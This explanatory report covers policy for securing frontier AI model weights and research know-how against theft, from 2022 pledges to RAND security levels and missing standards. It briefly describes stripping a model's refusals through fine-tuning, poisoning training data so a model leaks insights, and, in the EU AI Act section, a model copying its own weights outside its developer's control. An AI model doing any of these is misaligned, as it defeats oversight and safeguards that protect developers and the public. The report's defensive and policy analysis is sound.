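# Government policy for protecting advanced AI models from theft, and why early recommendations were general

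## What can be stolen and what a rule against theft must say

Model theft is the copying of an advanced AI model, or of the knowledge needed to build one, without its developer's permission. The first recommendations on the problem, in 2022 and 2023, were little more than advice to developers to invest in security. By December 2026, governments and researchers had added laws, export rules and lists of individual controls, and much of the debate had shifted to whether anyone can check and enforce them. That debate depends on what a thief would take and what a rule must contain to be binding.

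### Model weights and why a copy matters

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples until the network's answers improve. The trained weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone who copies those files has a copy of the model.

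A model's weights cost far more to produce than to use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which a thief avoids. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), someone who holds the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout of the network before training, and an expert may be able to infer it from the weights. RAND estimated the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or under $7 for a million words.

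The commercial value of advanced models has grown since then. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure to train models and run them for customers, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It also paused training of a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue.

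Governments also worry about what a thief could do with the model. A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it has none of these controls over a stolen copy. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights, and whoever holds them can train it away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to do this. The practice is common with models that developers publish for anyone to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 entries on the sharing site Hugging Face under "abliterated", the hobbyists' word for a model stripped of its refusals.

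Some of those refusals are important. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. State-associated groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. A foreign intelligence service or army with its own copy of a model could use it for such work without the developer seeing.

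The developer also cannot get the model back. A hosting site can take down a published file, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved it can keep it, alter it and pass it on. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of outright weight theft, as distinct from a leak. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy service would try to keep a theft secret.

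The loss from a theft shrinks over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve, so barriers to acquisition can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it permanently. Bengio and colleagues estimated at the start of 2026 that the best closed models led the best downloadable ones by less than a year. A stolen frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day) therefore loses much of its commercial value quickly. Its danger fades more slowly, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better model appears. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defences at later steps on the path to harm, around the other inputs a weapon needs.

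### Know-how and copied abilities

A rival can steal the research that produced a model's weights as well as the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples are a better network design, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick that makes a finished model run faster. A thief can use stolen weights at once, without doing any research. Using a stolen insight requires chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has them can apply it to improve every model they build from then on.

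Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing power on research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went into experiments and other research. A competitor who already knew what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the total. The estimate covers one company in one year, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

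Know-how is also much harder to protect than weights. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and sending one terabyte over a 100-megabit connection takes about 22 hours, which gives a security team a fair chance of noticing. RAND's 2024 benchmark for fairly modest attackers calls for keeping weights "exclusively on servers", which removes every route through an employee's laptop. No such restriction is practical for ideas, because they exist in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the heads of the people who work with them. Some of the most valuable ideas can be explained in a short conversation.

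Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker can reach an insight. They took 38 from RAND's work on weights. Five of the six new ones involve people or what can be seen or overheard: former employees, coaxing information out of staff in conversation, surveillance from inside the building, surveillance from outside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives insights away. The experts they consulted judged that even amateurs could use several of the 44 routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and departing staff.

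The report then sets out five insight security levels (ISLs), modelled on RAND's five levels for weights. For each ISL, the report assumes that the company already protects its weights to a suitable level. Each ISL also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection; monitoring software on key devices |
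| ISL2 | Individual professional hackers trying their luck | Access by job role; sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal sensitivity labels; named compartments of information; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Networks cut off from the outside; two-person access; radio shielding; travel rules; no remotely hosted AI coding assistants |
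| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Vetted staff; work only at approved sites; nobody with access to two top compartments; living quarters on site |

The main idea is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up the knowledge so that no single person, device or document reveals all of it. At the second level, this requires little more than habitual discretion. By the fifth, it rules out the usual way of doing AI research, in which people combine ideas from several areas, and the company would probably need government help to implement it.

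The levels are based on the judgement of twenty specialists, mostly from security, only one of whom counted AI research among their fields. They agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. People with an intelligence background thought shielded rooms were essential, while several from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Nobody has tested the levels against real attackers. The report leaves each company to decide which insights deserve which level, and a company might sensibly guard its weights at level four and its know-how at level two.

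Distillation causes a third kind of loss, and it requires no break-in. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. The method is ordinary and useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fine-tuned its V3 model on the output of its own R1 model for a reported $10,000 or so, according to Bengio and colleagues. Distillation becomes a loss when the teacher belongs to someone else and the student's maker collects the answers through customer accounts. Because the weights are never taken, even perfect security around them would not prevent this. Defences have to address accounts and patterns of use, and governments took up distillation later, largely as a separate problem.

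### The instruments

A government that wants better protection, or a company that wants to show it has some, can choose among seven instruments:

- A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, with little beyond its reputation at stake.
- A technical standard writes down agreed measures or results, which laws, contracts and auditors can then refer to.
- A reporting duty obliges a company to tell the government which models it is training, how it guards them, or when someone has broken in.
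- A procurement condition makes security a requirement for selling to the state.
- An export control forbids sending listed goods or data, such as advanced chips or weights, to certain destinations without a licence.
- An audit with penalties brings in an outside examiner and attaches a fine or another sanction to failure.
- A partnership gives companies what they cannot obtain alone, such as classified intelligence on who is attacking them.

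A policy's legal force is separate from its precision. A statute backed by heavy fines can require "adequate security" without defining it, while a voluntary pledge can name an exact control that any visitor could verify.

### Five questions

Before anyone can enforce a measure, its text, or some document that the text refers to, has to answer these:

1. Whom does it cover?
2. What does it protect?
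3. Against which attacker?
4. What must the company do?
5. Who checks, and what follows if the company fails?

Real rules often answer some questions and leave others open. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 55(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act as requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to protect those models from unauthorised access, release or theft. That settles whom the duty covers and what it protects. A Code of Practice specifies kinds of measures, including access controls, encryption, defences against insiders and simulated attacks. It is less specific about attackers, and each provider sets its own security goal in light of foreseeable threats. One such threat is that the model could copy its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control.

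Failing to specify the attacker matters because the cost of defence rises steeply from one class of attacker to the next. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), does specify which attackers it covers. They are hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It leaves determined state attackers to a stricter standard. The company's 2026 filing for investors describes the threat more broadly. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing mentions applicants hired under false identities, staff pressured by outsiders, and nation-states, without limiting the last group to those using untargeted techniques. A company could fully meet the ASL-3 standard and still lose its weights to a state that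 targeted it specifically.

A rule can set out a company's obligations in two ways. A prescriptive standard names the measure the company must take, such as "keep the weights on servers". An inspector can check this quickly, but the measure may be obsolete in three years. An outcome-based standard names the required result, such as "no criminal group can copy the weights", and lets the company choose how to achieve it. This kind of standard stays current longer but is far harder to verify, because a test team's failure to break in shows only that that particular team could not do it with the budget it had.

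Checking compliance is the least developed part of such a rule. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what the field most needed, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. Auditors therefore still lacked agreed methods in July 2026. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such assessments.

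### From a slogan to a rule

A company could comply with the recommendation that "developers should invest in cybersecurity" by buying one antivirus licence or by spending a billion dollars.

A rule that applies to "developers" would cover even a student with a small model on a laptop. If the rule instead applied to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a figure chosen here for illustration, a regulator could list the companies it covers. The number would need revising, because dangerous models would gradually fall below a fixed threshold as less computing power is needed to train them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

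A rule that requires only "cybersecurity" could refer to the payroll system. A rule against theft must say that it protects the model's complete weights, from the first saved version until the company publishes or destroys them. It must also cover backups, since RAND lists forgotten, less secure copies as an attack vector.

The drafters might decide that the rule should protect against organised criminals and the company's own employees. Keeping weights on servers hinders an outsider who has broken into a laptop, but not an employee with access to the server. The rule would therefore also have to require interfaces that let people and programs use the weights without being able to copy them out, a measure RAND places at its third level for weights. A complete rule would contain dozens of clauses like these two, because each attack vector can succeed independently of the others.

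"Invest" asks for spending and gives an inspector nothing to look at except a budget. With named measures there is something to inspect, and the rule can say who inspects it:

> A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations shall keep every copy of its weights, including backups, on servers listed in an inventory, and shall allow access only through interfaces that prevent copying. These measures must withstand organised criminal groups and the company's own staff. Each year an auditor approved by the regulator shall compare the inventory with the company's systems and attempt to extract the weights. A company that fails has 90 days to correct the fault, after which the regulator shall fine it for each further day and may order it to take the model offline.

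A company could comply fully with this rule while one of its researchers explained the training method to a stranger at a conference, or while a customer distilled the model through an ordinary account. Preventing those losses requires separate rules that protect different things and call for different measures.

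## 2022 and 2023: the first recommendations and voluntary promises

The people who first warned about model theft wanted AI companies to take the threat seriously. Most of what they published in 2022 and 2023 was advice, and they did not try to write a rule of this kind.

### Advice from researchers

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim, was one of the earliest appeals for better information security in AI. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Heim at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, but both wrote in a personal capacity. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work, and argued that a company developing it would have far too many weak points. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, and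 each developer of such a model has a laptop and needs some access to the model. Software adds more weak points, since the core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code, any of which could hide a flaw.

Ladish and Heim thought it "difficult but not extraordinarily difficult" to keep ordinary cybercriminals out of an AI project, and extremely difficult to keep out a state. They expected states to target AI companies more often as governments came to see AI as a strategic technology, even if those governments overrated it. Attackers much weaker than states were already getting into large companies. In 2020, for example, hackers who were probably teenagers manipulated a few Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

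The recommendations included some basic measures: up-to-date devices and software, end-to-end encryption, strong multi-factor authentication, staff training and background checks. But they stressed "threat awareness and investment in secure infrastructure, rather than any specific control", and readers with questions about specific controls were invited to get in touch.

A reader who had worked at two of the largest US technology companies posted a much more specific comment under the essay. The reader wrote that in a truly secure system, no individual would have full control of any machine. Software would make a change only when M out of N people agreed to it, where M is greater than the number of moles the company expects in the worst case. For example, if the company expects two moles working together, M is three. The reader thought the full design would be very expensive, and that only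 governments and the largest security-focused companies could achieve it.

In April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* similarly proposed that the law require "extra-stringent information security protections" for frontier models. These would cover computers, buildings and staff, and would start during training, but he did not define "extra-stringent". Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, and sat on Anthropic's board, but was not writing on behalf of either. His proposal to require a licence for developing frontier models was more useful, because a government cannot easily impose security requirements on companies it does not know about.

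Muehlhauser also suggested controlling the export of models above some threshold, for example those trained with at least $1 billion worth of computing power, and restricting customers' access so that distillation would be harder. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of the twelve ideas in enough detail for immediate use, though experts had begun drafting the specifics.

### The White House commitments

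On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third of eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

The companies agreed to give access to the weights only to people whose jobs required it. They also agreed to run a programme to detect insider threats, consistent with how they protected their most valuable trade secrets, and to store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

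An inspector could check the promise about access by comparing a list of accounts with a list of jobs. The promise about insiders is harder to use because its standard is each company's own practice. A company that protected its trade secrets badly could protect its weights just as badly and still keep the promise. The phrase "appropriately secure" gives an inspector no standard to apply.

The commitments were also narrow. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. The promise about weights therefore covered no model on the market when it was announced. The wording leaves unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or moved with time. Under the first reading, the promise would cover more models as developers overtook GPT-4, while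 under the second it would only ever cover a model ahead of all its rivals.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, but these had to cover only safety tests, limitations and effects on society. They did not have to explain how the company protected the model's weights. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

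In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien doubted how much force such promises would have without legislation. They also noted that the companies had not explained how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model that same month. It also promised to restrict access to its unreleased weights. The two were compatible because the promise still left a company free to release the weights it had agreed to protect.

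### Two people for every access

Four days after the announcement, Anthropic, one of the seven signatories, published *Frontier Model Security* (2023), which was much more concrete. It recommended "two-party control" for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. Nobody would have standing access to critical systems, so an employee who needed access would ask a colleague, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time.

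This is an M-out-of-N rule with M set at two, meaning two people must approve access, so it should stop one dishonest employee but not two who conspire. It also limits what an outsider can do with one stolen password. An attacker who finds a flaw in the approval software could still get around it, and Anthropic acknowledged that the measure depends on ordinary security practices. An inspector could check for accounts with permanent access, which would show that the rule was not being followed. Anthropic wrote that large technology companies already used the method widely and that small AI developers could afford it. Anthropic was still putting its own recommendations into practice at the time.

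The company also recommended two software standards. The Secure Software Development Framework comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute, and sets out practices for writing software securely. Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a scheme for protecting software as it goes from source code to finished product. Anthropic argued that the two together would give each model a chain of custody, so that anyone could trace a deployed model back to its developer. A chain of custody helps more against tampering than against theft, since a thief can still copy a model whose origin is documented.

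Anthropic also proposed a way to make the measures compulsory. A 2021 presidential order had led to security guidelines for software that the US government buys, and the software industry spent heavily to keep its federal contracts. Anthropic suggested setting the same condition for AI companies and the cloud providers that host their models, and said regulation could follow later. Since many frontier developers rented their computers from those providers, a rule for government suppliers would work almost like a rule for the whole market.

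### The UK menu and the joint guidelines

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Beforehand, it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain. The government described the guide as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and stressed that it was not mandatory policy.

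One of the menu's nine parts covered security controls, "including securing model weights", and listed eight practices. Several were sensible and fairly specific. A company should be able to restore its systems to a known safe state after a break-in, and should record the inputs to its models, because some attacks rely on repeated questions. It should also screen everyone with access to its assets, including temporary staff and contractors, as thoroughly as their roles require, and make its board responsible for protective security. But only one of the eight practices mentioned weights by name, and it advised companies to understand their assets and "take appropriate action to protect them".

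The companies' replies added little. Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* referred readers back to the July post for details on weights. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI used the wording of the White House commitment when it wrote that it was continuing to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards. It added one checkable fact, that it did not distribute the weights of such models to anyone except its partner Microsoft.

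Later that November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published joint guidelines for secure AI development, with support from agencies in more than a dozen other countries. The guidelines were voluntary, addressed providers of any AI system, and covered design, development, deployment and operation. The agencies warned that an attacker could steal a model directly by getting hold of its weights, or reconstruct it by querying it. They recommended standard security practices to protect the weights and controls on the query interface to prevent reconstruction. This advice was useful to a company building chatbots for shops, but a frontier developer worried about a foreign intelligence service would have found little new in it.

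### What people expected of attackers

Paul Nakasone, head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, had already warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models, as Ee and O'Brien noted. The White House adviser Anne Neuberger said that the government had briefed AI companies on such threats. But the July commitments mentioned "cyber and insider threats" without naming any attacker or specifying how strong it might be.

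RAND's 2023 interim report on protecting model weights was the first of these documents to begin with the ways a thief could get in. It listed about 40 attack vectors, from stolen passwords to physical entry and tampering with supplies, and cited evidence that attackers were using them. It also included a draft of the security levels that RAND completed the next year.

In late 2023, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect a single file of weights. He worried about opportunistic criminals, terrorist groups and well-funded state operations. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told VentureBeat that he was not worried about the models available then, but thought it "eminently plausible that within two years" models would matter greatly to national security, for example because someone could misuse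 them to develop biological weapons. He also said the industry was not on track to protect its weights against the attackers who would want them in a few years.

Others thought the concern was overblown. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued that there was still "quite limited" evidence that openly available models added risk beyond that of closed models or older technology. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, thought it was too late to stop the spread of weights, because people already knew how to train models and could download many for free. Clinton agreed that the open models of 2023 were not the main danger, and concluded that governments should regulate frontier models first.

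Nevo's forecast held up well, since by 2025 several developers were adding safeguards against the biological misuse he had described. There is less evidence of theft. No case had been publicly confirmed by the end of that year, although Bengio and colleagues mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email. They estimate that developers would need years to secure their hardware supply chains and buildings. A company that waited for proof of danger in 2025 would therefore have started that work too late.

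### The five questions

The table puts the five questions from the previous section to each of these texts.

| Text | Whom does it cover? | What does it protect? | Against whom? | What must they do? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish and Heim, 2022 | AGI developers, suppliers, policy researchers | Their systems and information | Criminals and states | Basic measures, then invest | Nobody |
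| Muehlhauser, April 2023 | Licensed frontier developers | Frontier models, from training onwards | Open | "Extra-stringent" protection | A licensing body, not yet designed |
| White House, July 2023 | Seven companies | Unreleased weights of models beyond the frontier | Hackers and insiders of unstated strength | Access by job, insider detection, secure storage | Nobody |
| Anthropic, July 2023 | Frontier developers and cloud providers | Models, weights and research | Insiders and advanced attackers | Two-party control, two software standards | Government buyers, perhaps regulators later |
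| RAND, interim report, 2023 | Frontier developers | Weights | Graded by strength | Draft security levels | Nobody |
| UK government, October 2023 | A few frontier developers | AI systems, including weights | Each company decides | Choose from eight practices | Nobody |
| UK and US cyber agencies, November 2023 | Providers of any AI system | The whole system | Each provider decides | Follow guidance for each stage | Nobody |

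The three official texts do not specify how strong an attacker the company must withstand or who would check its defences. Only two proposals included a checker. One came from Muehlhauser, writing in his own name, and the other from a company that would itself have had to pass the checks. The early agreement that weights needed special protection also came from a fairly small group. Three of the seven texts had a connection to Anthropic, where Ladish worked and Muehlhauser sat on the board.

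In October 2023, a US executive order required developers of certain powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and how they protected them.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies repeated, almost word for word, the general pledge to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards. They also agreed to publish frontier frameworks, documents in which each company would explain how it assessed severe risks and secured its unreleased weights. Each developer was still left to decide which attackers to defend against and which measures to use.

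## Why the first recommendations stayed general

Anthropic published advice on two-party control days after the White House pledge, so at least one of the seven signatories knew of useful measures that the pledge left out. A company may recommend a measure long before it is willing to promise it, but ignorance alone cannot explain the pledge's vague wording.

### No shared scale of attackers

In mid-2023, people drafting policy had no agreed way to say how strong a defence should be, or to distinguish a state's broad, untargeted attacks from its efforts against a single company. RAND did not publish its draft levels, which graded protection by the strength of the attacker, until late that year.

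The missing scale helps explain why the White House commitments did not say how strong an attacker the companies had to withstand, but it doesn't explain why the commitments named so few security measures. A company can require two people to approve every access without first deciding which attackers it wants to stop. When sixteen companies made the Seoul pledge in May 2024, RAND's draft had been public for about half a year, but they still named no class of attacker.

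Even with a scale available, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a research survey that drew on RAND's finished report, still listed the protection of weights as an open problem. It called for standards for data centre buildings, hardware and software, and for measures beyond those RAND had proposed.

### No technical standard to cite

A law or contract can be short and still precise if it cites a technical standard. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND report, examined how far existing documents covered the protection of weights. They took the 126 measures that RAND had proposed in 2024 for the second to fourth of its five security levels, and compared each with five sources:

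- NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls
- ISO/IEC 27002, an international list of information security controls
- the Cybersecurity Performance Goals of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
- *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from the National Security Agency
- PCI DSS, the payment card industry's rules for protecting card data

Several of the 126 measures had no formal standard. The report lists those it considers most critical and gives no total.

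| Area | Measures without a detailed standard |
|---|---|
| Weight storage | Training models against hostile inputs, and detecting suspicious inputs and outputs; monitoring interactions with the weights; new hardware protections |
| Model resilience | Detecting adversarial outputs; reconstructing outputs |
| Hardware | Continuous checks for compromise on every device with access |
| Security tools | High-quality honeypots (decoys that expose an intruder); monitoring systems that most employees cannot reach |
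| Testing | Software that keeps trying to copy the weights out; a team that periodically tries to break in and take them |
| Company policy | Treating details of the weight security system as sensitive; vetting investors and others with influence; putting leak prevention above other goals; four independent layers of security |

Mitch and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to the field being new. One of their examples is limits on outgoing data. With a cap of one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to send out a terabyte. But a model in use also sends answers to customers, so the limit must be high enough for that traffic. A standard would have to specify how to set the limit, and whether software may enforce it or only hardware, which is harder to tamper with. The report found no consensus on such questions and recommended pilot programmes.

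The hardware needed research too. Confidential computing keeps data such as weights in an isolated environment while a chip processes them. Some new AI chips support it, but as of 2025 nobody had used it at the scale of frontier training. The report projected that the largest data centres would hold millions of chips within a few years. Hardware security modules, devices that resist tampering with their contents, had not been scaled up to frontier models either.

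Other entries in the table needed no new science. In 2023, a committee could have written a rule on vetting investors, or one requiring a test team to attempt a theft every year. In these cases, the lack of a standard is a symptom of the general problem and does little to explain it.

RAND described its 2024 benchmarks as preliminary, so the comparison can show that a measure lacks a standard but not that it is worth having. The comparison also left out the fifth level, which is meant to stop the most capable states. It found "several" gaps among 126 measures, which suggests that existing documents covered most of them at least in part. The early drafters could therefore have cited SP 800-53 for many of these measures, though the National Security Agency's guidance did not appear until April 2024.

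A second comparison covered the data centres where companies train frontier models. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, surveyed widely used security standards and concluded that they were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls still apply. Ordinary defences inspect the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre, but training sends an enormous volume of traffic between the chips inside, where the usual inspection points do not exist. Training also produces checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model saved so that a long run can restart after a fault. FAI found that existing standards did not protect these copies well enough.

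The standards also lacked common terms for events such as the theft of model weights, and operators had to treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise. FAI recommended starting from the strictest set of SP 800-53 controls and adapting it. The security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also drew on a mix of six standards and guides between them, according to Mitch and colleagues.

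### Thousands of overlapping recommendations

Organisations had plenty of advice. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports and merged them into a single framework in *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The framework contains 258 recommendations, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”*. The researchers sorted these into 34 topics in five categories: governance, safety, security, privacy, and detection and response. They also gave each recommendation an "AI score" to show where new AI guidance overlaps with what organisations already do.

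Without the merged list, an organisation would have needed seven or more frameworks to cover the same ground. Many of the 7,000 recommendations must have been repeats, which suggests that writers of guidance kept restating the same basic advice and seldom developed it. The merged list still needed explaining, so CSET followed it with *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, which draws on more than 1,200 further resources to connect the recommendations with practical steps.

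The study is only indirect evidence about model theft, because CSET wrote for organisations adopting AI, most of which have no frontier weights to protect. Ten of the 34 topics concern security, including access control, network security and physical security, but none of the topic headings mentions weights or theft.

### Few known thefts and many secrets

Other industries often write detailed security rules after something has gone badly wrong. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights. Mitch and colleagues note that AI, unlike nuclear or electric power, has few precedents showing how a private company's security failure could seriously harm society. Without known cases, people drafting recommendations cannot easily show which measures would have stopped a thief, or persuade a company to pay for the expensive ones.

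RAND listed dozens of attack vectors even though it had no stolen frontier model to study. A stolen password or a bribed employee works in much the same way whatever the thief wants, so evidence from other industries applies to AI too. The lack of known thefts probably did more to reduce the urgency of detailed rules than to prevent anyone from writing them.

Secrecy further limits the evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence, so a company may not know who is targeting it or how. Companies also have good reason to hide their defences, and RAND's list includes keeping the sensitive details of the weight security system secret. But rules can be written without those details. A rule can require a honeypot without specifying its location, and SP 800-53 has remained useful despite being public for years.

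Governments sometimes withhold more than that. In August 2026 the White House did not plan to publish the details of a framework it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The column suggests that there was probably not much to hide yet. The framework concerns what models can do to others, so it is weak evidence about policy on model theft, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell a secret rule from an unfinished one.

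### Slow standards bodies and agencies without power

A new standard often takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. At that pace, a committee that began work on the day of the White House commitments would have finished between January 2025 and July 2026. CSET's *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023) adds that AI standards are difficult to develop because the field has no universal definitions and the technology has so many uses.

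Timing alone is a good excuse for the first texts being general, but it gets weaker each year. NIST can work quickly when it has a deadline. Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the institute published a batch of documents on the last day of a 270-day deadline set by a presidential order. They included a final report on secure software, but all of the guidance was voluntary. NIST has also begun a "Zero Drafts" pilot to produce early versions of standards faster. Mitch and colleagues warn that such drafts could fix a method in place before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

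This problem should also be smaller for model theft than for most AI topics. Models improve from month to month, but what needs protecting is still a set of files, and the rules for approving access to a file do not depend on how well the model writes code. The hardware measures are the main exception.

The agencies that wrote the guidance mostly could not compel anyone to follow it. In March 2026, slides from NIST (2026) still described the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing body, as working through voluntary agreements with frontier developers. Congress may see this lack of power as an advantage. Chemical Facility Security News (2025), a blog on security regulation, predicted some bipartisan support in committee for H.R. 3919, a House bill on AI security, partly because it included no regulatory authority or new spending.

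An agency without enforcement power can still write precise advice, but it has one less reason to. If it will never inspect companies, it does not need wording that an inspector could use, and if it depends on volunteers, it has to avoid driving them away. Mitch and colleagues expect that strict requirements could discourage companies from joining any voluntary scheme.

Staff cuts also make detailed guidance harder to write and maintain now. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, reported that the Trump administration had cut one federal agency with cybersecurity duties by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. These cuts came after 2023, so they cannot explain why texts from that year were general.

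### Cost and consensus

Strict security costs money and slows research, as Anthropic's training pause showed. A developer that accepts this delay alone may lose customers to less cautious rivals, though none would fall behind if all accepted it. Mitch and colleagues argue that companies may even have a reason not to invest in security if they believe their peers are not investing. Former employees of frontier developers have described lax security and blamed it on a wish not to slow down. A vague pledge suits companies in this position because each can sign it without knowing what the others will spend.

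If this account is right, some companies should welcome a detailed rule that binds their competitors too, and there is some evidence that they do. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the US government to develop standards for AI security, including confidential computing. In 2024 Google, IBM, Microsoft, Intel, NVIDIA and OpenAI joined a coalition to write open standards for AI security. But supporting a common standard is easier than meeting one, and a company that helps write the standard can keep its requirements easy to meet.

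The governments' own documents were vague for reasons other than competition between companies. The joint guidelines of November 2023 were probably vague because many parties had to agree on them. According to SC Media's *4 key takeaways from new global AI security guidelines*, experts from Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft and other organisations helped write them, and 16 nations besides the UK and the US endorsed them. The guidelines also had to cover every stage of every kind of AI system in 20 pages. The title of Dark Reading's article, *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules*, is a fair description of them.

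Groups can agree on details when a practice is well established and easy to adopt. In *Foundational Security Practices*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, recommends encrypting stored weights with a strong standard such as AES-256, and data in transit with TLS 1.2 or later. An inspector could check both in an afternoon. Both are common in ordinary computing, and neither requires a developer to change how its researchers work. Two-party control, which does require such a change, appeared in a document that Anthropic wrote alone.

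Cost and the need for consensus probably explain why the company pledges were general better than a lack of knowledge does. They explain the UK government's October 2023 menu of options less well, because it was vague even though only one government was behind it. That government wanted companies to write their own policies and had no standard for protecting frontier model weights to give them.

### The case for general rules

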